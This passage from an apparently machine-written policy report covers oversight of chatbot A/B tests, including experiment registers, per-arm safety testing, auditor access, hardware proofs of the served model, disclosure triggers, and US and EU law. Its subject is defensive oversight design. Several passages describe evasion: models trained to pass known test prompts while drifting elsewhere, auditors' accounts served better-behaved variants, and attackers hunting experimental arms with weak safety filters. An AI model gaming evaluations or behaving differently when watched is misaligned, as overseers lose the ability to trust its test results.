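Experiment software already holds most of these details, so it could generate much of each entry. Staff would still have to describe the change in words an outsider can understand. Limiting the register to experiments that could change what the model writes would keep that work manageable, even for a company that runs thousands of tests a year.

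### Safety results for each arm

A company could also be required to run a standard set of safety tests on every arm above a certain size. It would give the results to an auditor before the arm went live and publish them with the register entry. Readers of a system card would then have some evidence about how safe the chatbot was for users who did not have the default variant.

The size limit should be a number of people instead of a percentage, since 1% of ChatGPT's users is nine million people, while 10% of a small companion app's users might be a few thousand. A company could avoid any limit by splitting one large experimental arm into several nearly identical small ones, so the rule would have to count such arms together.

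Automated tests are relatively cheap. If 3,000 independent prompts produce no failures, the failure rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. Testing 200 experimental arms a year this way would take 600,000 prompts, a tiny number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Expert testing costs far more, so a regulator might require it only for new models.

These results would reveal only the problems that the tests can detect. OpenAI tested its April 2025 model before giving it to users, but did not require a test for sycophancy. Testing each arm separately also misses faults that appear only when two experiments overlap. A company could test the most common combinations of arms and a random sample of the others.

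### Auditors who can choose an arm

Experiment software such as Statsig's already lets a company assign a chosen account to a chosen arm. If the company gave auditors this control, they could examine an arm containing 5% of users from one account instead of dozens. In the earlier example, 200 prompts sent to the dangerous variant would have a 99.97% chance of producing at least one failure. Auditors would no longer miss arms or fail to reproduce results because of random assignment, and they could run these tests during the experiment.

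The company might recognize an auditor's account and give it a better-behaved version of the chatbot. To check for this, the auditor could statistically compare the answers its account receives with those given to ordinary accounts that have the same variant identifier.

Auditors would also see confidential information. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. To keep auditors independent, they want mandatory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry. These arrangements may soon matter more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

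### Proof of the model served

Users have to trust the company that an identifier or snapshot name is correct. Cai and colleagues examined a way to reduce this reliance, using a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor whose contents the operator cannot secretly alter. A proof could work as follows:

1. The company publishes a hash of the approved weights and software in the system card.
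2. The processor loads the model into the isolated area and calculates the hash itself.
3. The processor signs the result with a secret key from the chip's manufacturer.
4. The user's software checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The researchers measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model running on one Nvidia H100 chip. It reduced output by 15% when the chip handled one request at a time, but by only 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to commercial use. The wait for the first token rose by 9% with one request and 16% with 64. The slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

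The proof covers only what runs inside the isolated area. If the system prompt or router is outside it, the company can change either one without changing the hash. A valid proof also doesn't show that other users have the same variant, because every arm of an experiment could have its own valid proof. The method is therefore best at confirming that a safety result applies to the model that answered a particular request.

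Users would have to trust the chip manufacturer, and outsiders would need to be able to inspect the software that runs the model. Cai and colleagues consider getting providers to adopt the method the main obstacle. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show mathematically that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the weights, but it is much slower for large models.

### Triggers for disclosure and protection for testers

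Companies also need to know which changes they must report. Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules depend on vague terms such as "material change" and propose three reporting triggers instead.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model fully again, and possibly have its legal classification reconsidered |
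| Drift | A large enough change in answers to many fixed prompts, for example in their meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget per answer, or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Record the change in a disclosure log within a fixed time |

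The component trigger would have covered two of the changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026: the lower reasoning effort and the limit on reply length. The bug that deleted earlier reasoning is harder to classify, because Anthropic made the change that contained it deliberately, but a log entry would have described the intended change and not the bug. The drift trigger would have caught the bug only if the fixed prompts included sessions resumed after a long break.

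The proposal sets no minimum number of users, so the component trigger, read literally, would cover a new system prompt in even the smallest arm. A regulator could instead require a log entry for every arm and a full evaluation only for arms above a certain size.

Abraham and Bucknall leave the thresholds for regulators to decide. Small changes are hard to measure. Suppose a chatbot sides with the user in 10% of test conflicts before a change and 12% after it. With 1,000 prompts per version, chance could easily produce this difference, but with 10,000 it would be very unlikely to. The baseline also matters. If the threshold were three points and the company compared each version only with the previous one, five two-point increases would add up to ten points without any of them crossing the threshold. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would prevent this.

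Companies could also train their models to behave consistently on the known test prompts while their behavior on other prompts changed. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the test prompts regularly or giving secret ones to qualified outsiders, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They expect companies to object to the compliance costs and the loss of flexibility. They answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have rules for reporting and re-evaluating changes.

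Their second proposal is a safe harbor, which would legally protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. It is needed because six of the nine companies they reviewed have terms that forbid benchmarking or could be used against it. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a set period.

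A company that knew of a test in advance could treat the tester's account differently, so testers should be able to notify it afterward. Excluding commercial testers could leave out for-profit audit firms, which Brundage and colleagues see as part of the solution. Because testers may need dozens of accounts to find a rare arm, the safe harbor should cover opening them as well as benchmarking. Brundage and colleagues also want such protection to depend on following established good practice, so that it does not shield careless testers from liability. The safe harbor would cost companies little money, but they would have less control over who tests their products.

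### State laws on modified models and incidents

The two main state laws do not mention A/B tests. California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) is already in force. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and, as amended, closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois has also passed a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

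The California and New York laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they largely set the threshold themselves.

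A new model in an experimental arm would probably count as deployed, because neither law sets a minimum number of users. But both laws exclude making a model available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, and a company could argue that this describes an A/B test. The exclusion seems to fit outside testers better than customers doing their own work, though the wording is ambiguous. An arm that changes only the system prompt probably would not count unless the company's framework included such changes. A smaller model chosen by a router may fall below the computing threshold.

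When a report is required, it must include the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, but it need not identify the exact snapshot or any experiment. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which in these laws means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct. Testing a more flattering version of a chatbot on some users would not normally raise such a risk.

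The duty to report incidents is similarly narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by tampering with or theft of its weights; and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The suicide of one user after conversations with a chatbot would probably not qualify. California requires a report within 15 days and New York within 72 hours. Both require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. It does not have to identify the model variant, and reports are exempt from public records laws.

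Existing law may offer a way to cover experimental arms. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If a company's framework treated every arm above a certain size as a substantial modification, the state could hold the company to that rule. Pozza and colleagues note that a new office in New York can also make rules under the act. California is still working out how to apply its own law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices will matter well beyond the state.

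### EU rules on changes and access to data

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep documentation of general-purpose models up to date, evaluate the most powerful models, and report serious incidents involving them. Abraham and Bucknall point out that neither the act nor its code of practice clearly defines when a change requires disclosure or a new evaluation. Official guidelines give an indicative threshold based on computing power, but it mainly concerns further training and doesn't help with a new system prompt, which requires no training.

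The code of practice, which companies can sign voluntarily, covers more kinds of change. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter must update its report to the EU's AI Office when a change materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable. Further training, new tools and more computing power per answer can all have this effect. An experimental arm could require an update if the change was serious enough, but an ordinary test of tone probably would not. The report goes to the regulator, so users would not learn which arm they had been in.

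The EU's definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's and includes a single death or serious harm to one person's health. A suicide linked to an experimental variant could therefore qualify. Small effects on many people are less likely to qualify. Raman and colleagues criticize the code for prioritizing serious incidents over the combined effect of many biased answers.

European rules on platform data come closest to covering experiments directly. Under the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. The 2025 regulation that sets out the procedure lists A/B test results as an example of the data they can request. Those results would qualify whether the test changed the model or only the system prompt, provided that the study concerned such a risk.

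However, this applies only to services the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Google Search, Instagram and X are designated, so researchers might be able to request data about chatbots built into them. A separate chatbot app is covered only if the Commission designates it. Researchers must also know enough to make a specific request, which is difficult without a register of experiments.

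Users in the EU may also be able to use the GDPR to request the record of which experimental arm their account was in, since that record is probably personal data. A company normally has one month to reply.

### The DETOUR Act and the 2026 bills

In July 2023, four US senators from both parties proposed rules specifically for experiments on users. The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023), or DETOUR Act, would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period, a threshold that ChatGPT almost certainly exceeds today. It would have covered behavioral or psychological research with interventions designed "to alter or manipulate the emotions of users".

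For such research, a company would have needed each user's express consent, and accepting general terms of service would not have been enough. Users could have withdrawn later, and no one under 17 could have given valid consent. At least every 90 days, the company would have had to tell affected users the general purpose of the research and publicly disclose any covered research meant to increase engagement or sales. An independent review board could have approved, changed or rejected each study. The company would have appointed the board, but would have had to register the board's members, their pay and any conflicts of interest with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

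Few chatbot A/B tests would clearly have counted. Facebook's emotional contagion study would have counted because the researchers designed it to affect users' feelings. OpenAI could have argued that its April 2025 test was designed to improve ChatGPT's helpfulness and personality, even if the model affected users' emotions. A definition based on effects would cover more tests, but a company often can't know the effects in advance. An earlier U.S. Senate draft required a review board for behavioral experiments "of any purpose". That wording would have been harder to avoid but could have covered thousands of trivial tests.

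The bill never left committee. BillTrack50 (2023) records it as dead on January 3, 2025, and AGORA's *DETOUR Act* (2023) lists it as defunct.

The main proposals in Congress in late 2026 would regulate models rather than experiments. Hashim and colleagues compare three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An experimental arm would need approval only if giving a model to some users counted as releasing it, and a new system prompt might not count as a new model.

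*Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports on another proposal, a Senate measure whose disclosure requirements the FTC would enforce. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, which probably would not cover a change that makes a chatbot slightly more flattering.

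### Which objections hold

Telling users which arm they are in can change their behavior and bias the experiment. An opaque code such as "k7f3" largely solves this because it does not reveal whether a user has the new variant or the old one. Some users would work it out by comparing codes online, but if 1% of an arm's users did so and became 10% less likely to return, the arm's average return rate would fall by only 0.1%. A company unwilling to accept even this effect could use a sealed code, which looks different on every reply and can be decoded only by the company or an auditor. However, users could then no longer compare their variants themselves.

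A register could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Delaying publication works well for products the company soon releases. xAI released Grok 4.1 three days after its silent rollout ended, so a register entry published 90 days later would have given away little. Delay works less well for abandoned ideas and the full text of system prompts, which the company could show only to auditors. California and New York already let developers remove trade secrets from published safety documents, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

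The most serious objection to public codes is that they could help attackers. An attacker who found an experimental arm with a weak safety filter could post its code, and others could open accounts until they got the same code. Making the code opaque would not prevent this, because attackers only need to match it. Delaying disclosure would help only if the company had replaced the filter by then. Public codes should therefore leave out security filters, and auditors should receive that information privately.

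Companies could also send users too many notices. Raman and colleagues warn that transparency can do harm if it exposes sensitive information or takes too much effort to use. A searchable register avoids sending notices to everyone, but someone still has to decide which entries matter. A company's own judgment is not always reliable. Anthropic, for example, saw no problem with its limit on Claude Code's replies in weeks of internal testing. Auditors could examine a random sample of the entries a company marked as minor.

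Disclosure only to auditors would protect companies' secrets and keep experiments blind, but it would not help users or academics trying to reproduce a failure. Auditors could partly address this by accepting sealed codes from the public and telling two people whether their replies came from the same variant, without revealing the variant.
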